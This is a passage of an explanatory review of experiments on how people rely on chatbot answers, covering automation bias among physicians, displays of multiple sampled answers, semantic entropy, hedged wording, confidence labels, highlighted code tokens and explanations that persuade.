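A trial in Pakistan tested people with professional expertise and much longer AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients, but only for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

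| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores was 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of those cases.

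The physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training and access to other sources did not prevent the wrong advice from doing harm.

Every participant in the trial had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost more. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to training or no training, and then to sound or flawed advice. If untrained physicians lost 25 points because of the errors and trained ones lost 14, the training would have prevented 11 points of harm. The researchers would also need to compare the two groups when the advice was sound, in case the training made physicians reject correct diagnoses.

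## Experiments that show users several answers to one question

Besides learning in a lesson that a chatbot's answers vary, people can see it in an interface that runs one request several times and displays the results together. If one recipe calls for 500 g of flour and the one beside it calls for 400 g, a cook can see that they can't both be right without understanding sampling. Researchers had reason to expect such displays to help, because similar ones had already worked for laboratory measurements and bus times.

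### Showing uncertainty as a set of outcomes

People often misread charts that summarise uncertainty, such as error bars, which mark the range that contains most of the measurements. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested an alternative called a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation that briefly shows one possible result after another, each drawn at random.

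The researchers showed 288 people charts of two chemicals, A and B, in vials of sea water, and asked how many vials out of 100 contained more B than A. A third saw error bars, a third violin plots (shapes that are widest at the most common values) and a third the animation, which changed every 0.4 seconds. For one chart, the right answer was 76, and people who saw the animation were off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 35 for violin plots and 42 for error bars. Across all four charts of this kind, the average error was 9 to 13 points with the animation and 35 to 63 with the other two.

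With the animation, people could simply count the frames in which B was higher. The animation was less useful for questions about a single chemical, and it was worse than the other charts for estimating an average when the measurements varied widely. Counting frames also gives only a rough estimate if there are few of them. If the true share is q and a person watches n frames, the standard error of her estimate is

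√(q(1 − q) / n)

If the true share is 76%, the standard error of a viewer's estimate is about 13.5 percentage points after ten frames and 4.5 points after 89, the median number that people watched. Ten chatbot answers give a similarly imprecise estimate of how often the chatbot gives a particular answer.

A quantile dotplot shows a set of outcomes in one still picture. In *When(ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Kay, Kola and colleagues designed it for phone apps that predict bus arrivals. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) describes a version with 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. In a bus app, three dots before 8:05 would mean a 15% chance that the bus arrives before then. Kay and colleagues found that people's probability estimates varied slightly less with dotplots than with smooth curves.

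Dotplots also led to better decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. People who saw 50-dot plots earned an average of 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no information about uncertainty.

The dots in a bus forecast represent possible arrival times, and developers can check the forecast against real buses. Repeated chatbot answers, however, represent what the model tends to produce. If 19 of 20 recipes call for 400 g of flour, the cook learns that the chatbot nearly always gives that amount, but the cake may still need 500 g.

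### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing more than one answer helps people. They first looked at how ChatGPT's answers differ. In September 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception. They then repeated each question, reworded it or asked whether the answer was correct, which gave them 60 pairs of answers to compare. In some pairs, the main answers differed. In others, the main answer was the same, but one answer had more details, different details or a fuller explanation. The most common difference was in wording alone.

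The main experiment had 252 participants, all native English speakers from the United States or the United Kingdom. It used a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? The researchers ran GPT-3.5 until it produced one passage with the right answer, the United Kingdom, and one with a wrong answer, Germany. They edited the passages by hand to match in structure and detail, and made paraphrases of each. Participants first answered the question themselves, then read one, two or three passages and answered three questions about the content. They could not look anything up. Finally, they rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

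Lee and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of disagreement between passages, holding constant other factors such as the share of passages that were correct. Disagreement lowered participants' ratings of the AI's capacity by 0.16 standard deviations (95% CI 0.09 to 0.23) and raised their comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations (95% CI 0.07 to 0.20). Without the adjustment, average comprehension was similar whether or not the passages agreed. The adjusted gain appeared among people who read two passages but not among those who read three, perhaps because three were too many to compare carefully.

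A higher comprehension score doesn't show that people caught more errors. The first of the three questions asked for the country, the second for a detail that the passages worded differently, and the third for a detail that all the passages shared. A participant could answer the last two by reading carefully, without deciding which passage was wrong. The right answer to the first was the United Kingdom even for people whose passages all named Germany, so they could understand everything they read and still get the question wrong. Someone who read one correct and one incorrect passage and chose the United Kingdom might have spotted the error, guessed or kept her original answer.

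The researchers also measured how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. Among people who read three passages and whose first answer differed from the AI's, 19 of 21 switched when the passages agreed, and 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer when the passages split two to one. This difference could be due to chance. Among everyone who started with a different answer and saw no disagreement between passages, 54 of 57 switched, but 15 of those 57 had read only one passage.

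Separating good switches from bad ones gives a clearer picture:

| | All passages agreed | Passages split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Person started right, AI's main answer was wrong | 18 of 19 switched (95%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |
| Person started wrong, AI's main answer was right | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 27 of 38 switched (71%) |

Disagreement among the answers made people less likely to follow the majority, by almost the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. It seems to have made them more suspicious of answers in general.

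Participants' comments help explain this. Some who noticed a conflict chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Others counted how many passages gave each answer, like the person who was confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". None of these methods reliably identifies the correct answer.

Seeing different answers didn't help all participants understand why they differed. Some thought the AI was confused by conflicting information, and others thought it had retrieved the wrong information. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that interfaces explain why answers differ as well as showing that they do.

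The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. They argue that a second answer from a highly accurate model is seldom needed and could introduce an error. Their evidence for the cut-off is weak, because when they resampled their data to imitate models of different accuracy, the comprehension benefit of showing two answers grew as accuracy rose. All the data also came from one question about one fact, so the best number of answers could differ for a recipe or a legal problem.

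### Ten answers at once

Swoopes and colleagues tested a larger set of answers. Each of their 19 participants worked on one question, first alone and then with three displays of GPT-4's output: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with highlighting. The researchers told participants to imagine having asked the same question on ten separate occasions. After each display, participants completed questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

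The type of display had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It measured how people felt about the system but did not compare how often they accepted right and wrong answers.

The highlighting used an algorithm called Positional Diction Clustering, which finds passages that are similar in structure and meaning across answers and gives them the same colour. The highlighting was meant to save people from reading the same point ten times, but it did not detectably reduce their workload. Swoopes and colleagues suggest that the colours may have added as much effort as they removed, or that people may not have read the ten answers closely enough to need help.

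Highlighting similarities also carries a risk. If all ten recipes give the same wrong baking time, the colour draws attention to their agreement. Lee and colleagues recommend highlighting differences instead. That would direct the cook to the conflicting amounts of flour, but it wouldn't help the cook notice the wrong baking time.

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier interface, displays one main answer and lets users check it claim by claim. For each claim, users can see which other samples from the same model support or contradict it. A cook could check the flour amount this way without reading ten whole recipes, though the evidence would still come from the model she is trying to check.

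The interviews by Swoopes and colleagues show how differently people interpret a set of answers. Two participants who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn saw the same main answer each time. One took the consistency as a sign that the model might be drawing on "a reliable source or database", and so trusted it. The other said they "wouldn't even check Google". The main answer was right, but both could have reasoned the same way about a consistent error. Another participant, described earlier, took variety in the answers as a sign of broad knowledge.

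Variation among the answers also made some people see the system as more human, although showing ten answers at once had seemed a good way to remind them that they were using a machine. One participant pointed out that a person who answers a question ten times will use different words but keep to the same main point.

A logic puzzle produced sharper disagreement. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, because Keira's brother must be younger than she is. Of the ten answers the researchers published as an example, eight began by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, so a reader who followed the majority of the opening lines would have been wrong.

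One participant concluded from the conflicting answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, asked to rate how well they could predict the system's behaviour, said they had no idea what it would do the next time. This second remark expresses a belief about the next run rather than trust in a single answer, and seeing several answers seems to have corrected any expectation that the model would repeat itself. But neither remark shows that the participant could tell which answers were right.

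### Advisers that agree and advisers that split

A larger experiment on conflicting advice, reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), supports the idea that agreement makes people more willing to follow both good and bad answers. The 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend or would want to see a date again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their predictions.

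The advisers were decision trees, which are simple programs that sort cases with a series of questions. GPT-4o wrote out the reasons for their predictions. Each tree was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but different trees could be wrong about different people. This made it possible to compare advice from several advisers without making any of them more accurate.

Participants made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (68% versus 64%), but not reliably on the reoffending task. With five advisers, they were not significantly more accurate than with one on any of the three tasks.

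The next table covers people who had three advisers and whose first prediction differed from the majority's. The second and third columns show how often they adopted correct advice, and the last two show how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

| Task | Adopted right advice, all agreed | Adopted right advice, split two to one | Kept own right answer, all agreed | Kept own right answer, split two to one |
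|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. One dissenting adviser raised this to 60% but also nearly halved the rate at which people accepted good advice.

With five advisers, people's accuracy improved after they saw a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Their confidence fell after the three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and the effort of reconciling so many opinions. In the study's comments sections, some people said they followed a majority because they felt pressure to go along with it, while others said they treated it as a vote that was likely to be right.

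The second explanation can be sensible. Unanimous advice in this experiment was more accurate than divided advice, so following it often helped. But the trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so they could make the same mistakes. The experiment also presented them as separate AI advisers, and people might give less weight to agreement if they knew all the answers came from one chatbot. The experiment didn't test this.

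### Contradictions inside an answer

A single answer can also contradict itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied such contradictions in two stages. In June 2024, they watched 16 people think aloud while each used ChatGPT-4o to answer three factual or mathematical questions.

ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people followed it in 9 of them. It was right in 34, and they rejected only one of those answers. In the remaining case, it gave no answer at first. When the researchers encouraged people to ask follow-up questions, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the answer, 44 of 47 final answers stayed the same and the other three changed from wrong to right. People became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8. One reason they gave for becoming more confident was that ChatGPT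 had repeated its answer.

Some conflicting answers did prompt useful checks. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla presented its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later, in the same chat, to 2006, so the participant asked about the individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. The conflict gave the participant a specific fact to check, which a general feeling that the system is unreliable would not have done.

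The second stage was an experiment with 308 people in August 2024. It introduced Theta, the fictitious system that Chen and colleagues later used in their test of videos about AI. Each participant used Theta's help to answer eight questions that had two possible answers each. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

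| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. When there was no explanation, sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

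Kim and colleagues did not plan the contradictions but found them afterwards, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none for right ones. People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time on average. Contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the extra agreement that consistent explanations produced.

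These three contradictions were unusually helpful because each explanation contained the fact that refuted the answer. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader could work out that the share was about half. Most people who saw a contradiction still accepted the wrong answer.

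The benefit also depends on how often contradictions accompany errors. In Kim's experiment, every contradiction marked a wrong answer, so a person who noticed one could safely reject the answer. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, contradictions accompanied right answers as often as wrong ones, so rejecting contradictory answers would not have helped. Many errors also come without contradictions. Nine of Kim's 12 wrong explanations were consistent, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes the same of many factual errors.

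Sources can expose a consistent error because they come from outside the model, but only if people open them. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

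Later experiments that showed users supporting evidence had mixed results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents with help from either retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made them rely on the AI more and miss more of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less, with some tendency to reject right answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer to evidence from research papers. The interface lowered people's trust in the language model but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it.

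### How much a second answer can reveal

Repeating a request can't expose an error that the model makes on every run. For other errors, the value of a second answer depends on how often the model repeats the error. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer to a request with probability w. If that answer appears first, a second independent run exposes the error by giving a different answer with probability 1 − w. This happens 90% of the time when w = 0.1, but only 10% of the time when w = 0.9.

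More runs help. If the first of n answers is wrong, the chance that at least one of the others differs from it is

1 − wⁿ⁻¹

| Chance that a run gives this wrong answer (w) | Two answers expose the error | Three answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Expose" here means only that the answers conflict. With w = 0.9 and ten answers, a typical set contains nine copies of the same wrong answer and one different answer, so a reader who follows the majority will still be wrong.

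The average value of w is also a misleading guide to how many errors a second answer will expose, because users are most likely to meet the errors that recur often. Suppose a cook sends a chatbot 200 requests. On 100 of them it gives a certain wrong answer 10% of the time, and on the other 100 it does so 90% of the time. She will receive about 10 wrong first answers from the first group and 90 from the second. A second run exposes about 9 errors in each group, which is 18% of the total, whereas the average w of 0.5 would suggest half.

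Liu and colleagues' paired runs of programming agents support the same conclusion, since a second attempt after a failure succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time. Two failed programs could still differ in ways a programmer might notice.

A second answer can still save more time than it takes. With the error rate and times in the earlier recipe example, it takes one minute and saves an average of 1.8 minutes if it lets the cook correct 18% of the errors. She should still check the cookbook.

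All this assumes that the runs are independent, so asking "are you sure?" in the same chat doesn't count as another run. An answer from a new chat is closer to independent, as long as the chatbot's memory feature doesn't carry information over.

### How much disagreement to expect

People can also read too much into disagreement. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows this for questions with two possible answers. Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem holds that if each member of a group is independently right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Sasahara and colleagues point out that visible disagreement also becomes more common as the group grows.

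If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that n answers all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a 90% chance of being right (p = 0.9), two answers disagree 18% of the time. Ten answers include some disagreement 65% of the time, although the majority is right more than 99% of the time. A cook who rejected a recipe whenever ten answers disagreed would therefore reject much good advice. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 answers, at least two will differ from the majority in about 61% of cases, while the majority is almost certain to be right.

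The size of the majority shows how much weight it deserves. If a answers are on one side and b on the other, and p is above one half, the odds that the larger side is right are

(p / (1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

The chance that the majority is right depends only on how many more answers it has than the minority. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, the majority in an eight-to-six split has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as two answers that agree. Many people would probably find the two that agree more convincing.

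The formula requires a value for p, which users can't work out from the answers alone. A model that is right on 30% of runs produces the same pattern of agreement and disagreement as one that is right on 70%, but with the 30% model, each extra answer makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Users can't substitute the model's average accuracy on the subject either, since a chatbot that is usually good at recipes may be wrong about a particular one on most runs.

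Sasahara and colleagues recommend that interfaces show users how much disagreement to expect and how large the majority is. They also recommend keeping any minority answer visible if it contains a warning of serious danger. Their results come from calculations, and they did not test these displays on people.

A model that is asked the same question several times can repeat the same plausible mistake in every answer. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a method for catching these mistakes that rewords the question and also puts it to other models. Even different models may share training data and make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

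### Alternative answers in current products

Most chatbots gave only one answer to each question when these experiments began. Swoopes and colleagues name Google Bard, which could return three responses at once, as an exception. Some newer products compare answers from different models instead. Tsuchiya and Baba describe TeamAI, a workspace that sends one prompt to several models and displays their answers side by side. The AI search company Perplexity has a Model Council feature that sends a question to three models, according to *Model Council in Perplexity*, a Product Hunt launch listing. Another model then merges the answers and highlights where they agree and conflict.

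Merging the answers into one saves reading time, but it adds a step that can go wrong. If the merging model misses a conflict between the answers, the user won't see the disagreement that separate answers would have shown. None of the experiments described here compared a merged answer with separate ones.

Companies have since replaced the language models used in these experiments, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Tsuchiya and Baba's 2026 experiment is the most recent to show people several answers, but it used decision trees. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so their answers may conflict less often. A second answer could expose a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors, depending on how consistently the models repeat them, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

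## Experiments with confidence scores, hedged wording and marked passages

At 250 words a minute, the cook needs about 12 minutes to read ten 300-word recipes, twice as long as it takes to check one recipe against a cookbook. Designers have therefore tried quicker ways to warn users, such as showing a confidence score, adding a phrase like "I'm not sure", or marking a doubtful passage.

### Turning ten answers into one score

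Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of how much a model's answers to the same request differ in meaning, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They designed it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. A model that confabulates may give incompatible answers to the same factual question on separate runs, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains.

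*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* outlines the method. The software first samples several answers to the same request. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing, using a program that judges whether one statement follows from another. "500 g of flour" and "half a kilo of flour" go into one group, and "400 g of flour" goes into another. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups:

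H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and the result is in bits. If seven of ten recipes call for 500 g and three for 400 g, the entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3), which is 0.36 + 0.52, or 0.88 bits.

| Split of ten answers | Contribution of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 7–3 | 0.36 and 0.52 | 0.88 bits |
| 5–5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit |

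The score rises steeply as soon as any answers conflict. A 9–1 split scores 0.47, and a 7–3 split scores nearly as high as a 5–5 split, even though only the 7–3 split has a majority. The score also doesn't depend on which group is right, so seven recipes with 500 g and three with 400 g score the same as the reverse. Ten recipes that all wrongly call for 400 g score zero, as would ten correct ones.

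A score of zero can also occur by chance. If a model gives a wrong amount on 10% of runs, ten samples will contain no wrong amount about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than scores based on token probabilities, and it works with different models without retraining. But it requires the model to write several answers for each one the user sees.

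### Hedged wording

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People reacted very differently to "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which a designer might think were interchangeable. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the figures are rough.

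To find out whether hedging helps people, researchers also need to know which answers were right. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. The experiment ran in September 2023, before the one on contradictions described earlier. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictitious search engine. Four of these answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web.

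One group saw no hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue about whether the answer was right. The table shows how often participants' own final answers were correct:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
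|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer hedged | 89% | 52% |
| General group, answer not hedged | 95% | 33% |
| General group, answer hedged | 83% | 48% |

A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when the AI was wrong. With general wording, the drop was 12 points and the gain was 15. This breakdown was exploratory, but across all the questions, people in the first-person group were significantly more accurate than those who saw no hedges (73% vs. 64%). The general group's improvement could be due to chance.

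Random hedges can help people only if they prompt a check or make people rely more on their own judgment. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot with only six participants, Sohn, Hong and Park likewise found that people opened the source for 70% of answers with hedging, up from 30% without it. Hedges that match a model's confidence could help more, since Steyvers and colleagues found signs that such wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

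First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges. This reluctance would be a drawback if the system were usually right, but in the experiment it was wrong half the time, and people without any AI did at least as well as the hedged groups.

Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed doubt. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer, for example because it had found conflicting or unreliable information. The explanations the researchers report do not include the possibility that the system would answer differently on another run.

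### Confidence labels and source icons

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested labels on a much larger scale. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The chatbot gave either a right or a wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

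Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had source icons, a "high" or "low" confidence label, a speech bubble with the same information, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the averages were:

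| | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

An arbitrary confidence level changed people's ratings by only 0.15 points, but this was about as much as the answer's correctness changed them. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between right and wrong answers, so high confidence also made a dangerous dose look slightly more accurate.

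The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points among people who had seen a right answer and fell by 1.42 among those who had seen a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer detectably affected trust, but trust fell further when the chatbot had been wrong with high confidence.

Participants judged a single screenshot and had nothing to gain or lose, so the ratings don't show how often they would have acted on the answer. Because the confidence levels were arbitrary, the experiment also can't show how much an accurate label would help.

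Even an accurate confidence label can mislead people who misunderstand it. In interviews with eight AI users, some took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

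Few people seem to look for confidence information. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the least common ways of checking an answer.

### Marked passages in code

Unlike a label for a whole answer, marks on individual words could show the user where to look for mistakes, provided the marks fall on them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of placing these marks. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each had ten minutes per task to correct three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code.

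One version of the interface marked tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 69%. Another marked tokens that people were likely to edit. The researchers identified these by asking other programmers to fix the same programs and selecting every token that at least four out of six changed. Both versions marked about the same amount of text.

| | No marks | Low-probability tokens marked | Tokens likely to need editing marked |
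|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on low-probability tokens. The difference in tests passed could be due to chance.

The low-probability marks often fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable. A model can choose among many good names, so each one has a low probability even though none is a mistake. Marks would be just as useless in a recipe where a chatbot could write "mix", "stir" or "combine". One programmer called the marks "noise" and ignored them, as operators ignore frequent false alarms.

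Vasconcelos and colleagues compared how programmers treated the same tokens with and without marks, to separate the effect of marking from the choice of which tokens to mark. Programmers changed or deleted tokens that were likely to be edited 65% of the time when they were marked and 46% when they were not. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%.

Marks on likely edits worked well partly because other programmers had already corrected the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody had corrected. All three programs contained errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether marks would lead people to damage a correct program.

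Marks may also make unmarked code look safe. In one task, deleting a marked "0" was enough to pass the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers who saw this mark missed the rare case, about the same rate as in the other two versions. These three submitted their code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes for those who missed it in the other versions. The groups are too small to show that the mark made them careless.

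### Explanations that persuade

Many chatbots display a summary of their reasoning beside the answer. In May 2026, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited secondary-school graduates, who knew some science but probably could not solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of which were right, and earned a bonus for correct judgments.

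| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 42% |

"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increased it, but by their own definition it was highest when people saw no explanation. This share falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones.

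The rate at which people accepted wrong answers is easier to interpret. It was 4 percentage points higher with a one-sided argument than with no explanation, and 7 points lower with arguments on both sides. Each condition had 25 people and about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of up to about 14 points could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are worth testing further, but these results don't show that they work.

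Participants were poor at judging which explanations helped them evaluate answers correctly. They rated one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation. When they found the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but their judgments were right only 56% of the time.

### Why calibrated trust may not improve decisions

Accurate confidence scores avoid the problem of persuasive text, but they may not help people make better decisions. Palod and colleagues cite *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), which found in an experiment that confidence scores calibrated people's trust without making their decisions more accurate.

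Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives the cook 50 recipes labeled "90%" and another 50 labeled "60%", and the labels are accurate. Then 45 recipes in the first group and 30 in the second are right. The labels lead her to correctly trust the first group more, instead of trusting every recipe equally.

If her only alternative is to guess, and her guesses are right half the time, she should follow the chatbot in both groups. She then gets 75 good recipes with or without the labels. She knows that 20 of the 50 recipes labelled "60%" are wrong, but she can't tell which ones because they all have the same label. Palod and colleagues attribute the result to people being unable to tell right outputs from wrong ones within the same confidence band.

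The labels would help if the cook had a better alternative for the doubtful recipes. If her own judgment were right 70% of the time on those, she could use it instead of the chatbot and get 35 of them right, for a total of 80. People often lack such an alternative because the questions that are hard for an AI are hard for them too.

A cookbook would be better than her own judgment, but the labels might not change how she uses it. The chances of an error in the two groups are 10% and 40%, both above the 3% break-even point in the earlier example, so she should check every recipe.

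### The limits of confidence signals

Finer labels would help only if the underlying signal separated right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC (the AUC described earlier), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published AUROC values in May 2026. On realistic factual questions, most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Newer models may do better, but answering more questions correctly doesn't by itself raise AUROC.

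The review uses a simulation to estimate how many correct answers a developer would have to withhold at such AUROC values. The simulated model answers 25% of questions wrongly, and its developer withholds doubtful answers until only 5% of those it still shows are wrong. This means withholding 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. To withhold less than 5% of the correct answers, the developer would need a signal with an AUROC of at least 0.95, which no method in the review reached on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

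A chatbot could flag the doubtful answers instead of withholding them. For 100 recipes, 25 of them wrong, the same figures give:

| AUROC | Right recipes flagged | Wrong recipes flagged | Wrong recipes not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 39 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| 0.85 | 21 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

At 0.71, most of the flags are false alarms. A clearer icon or a better phrase can't fix this, because it would still be based on the same signal.

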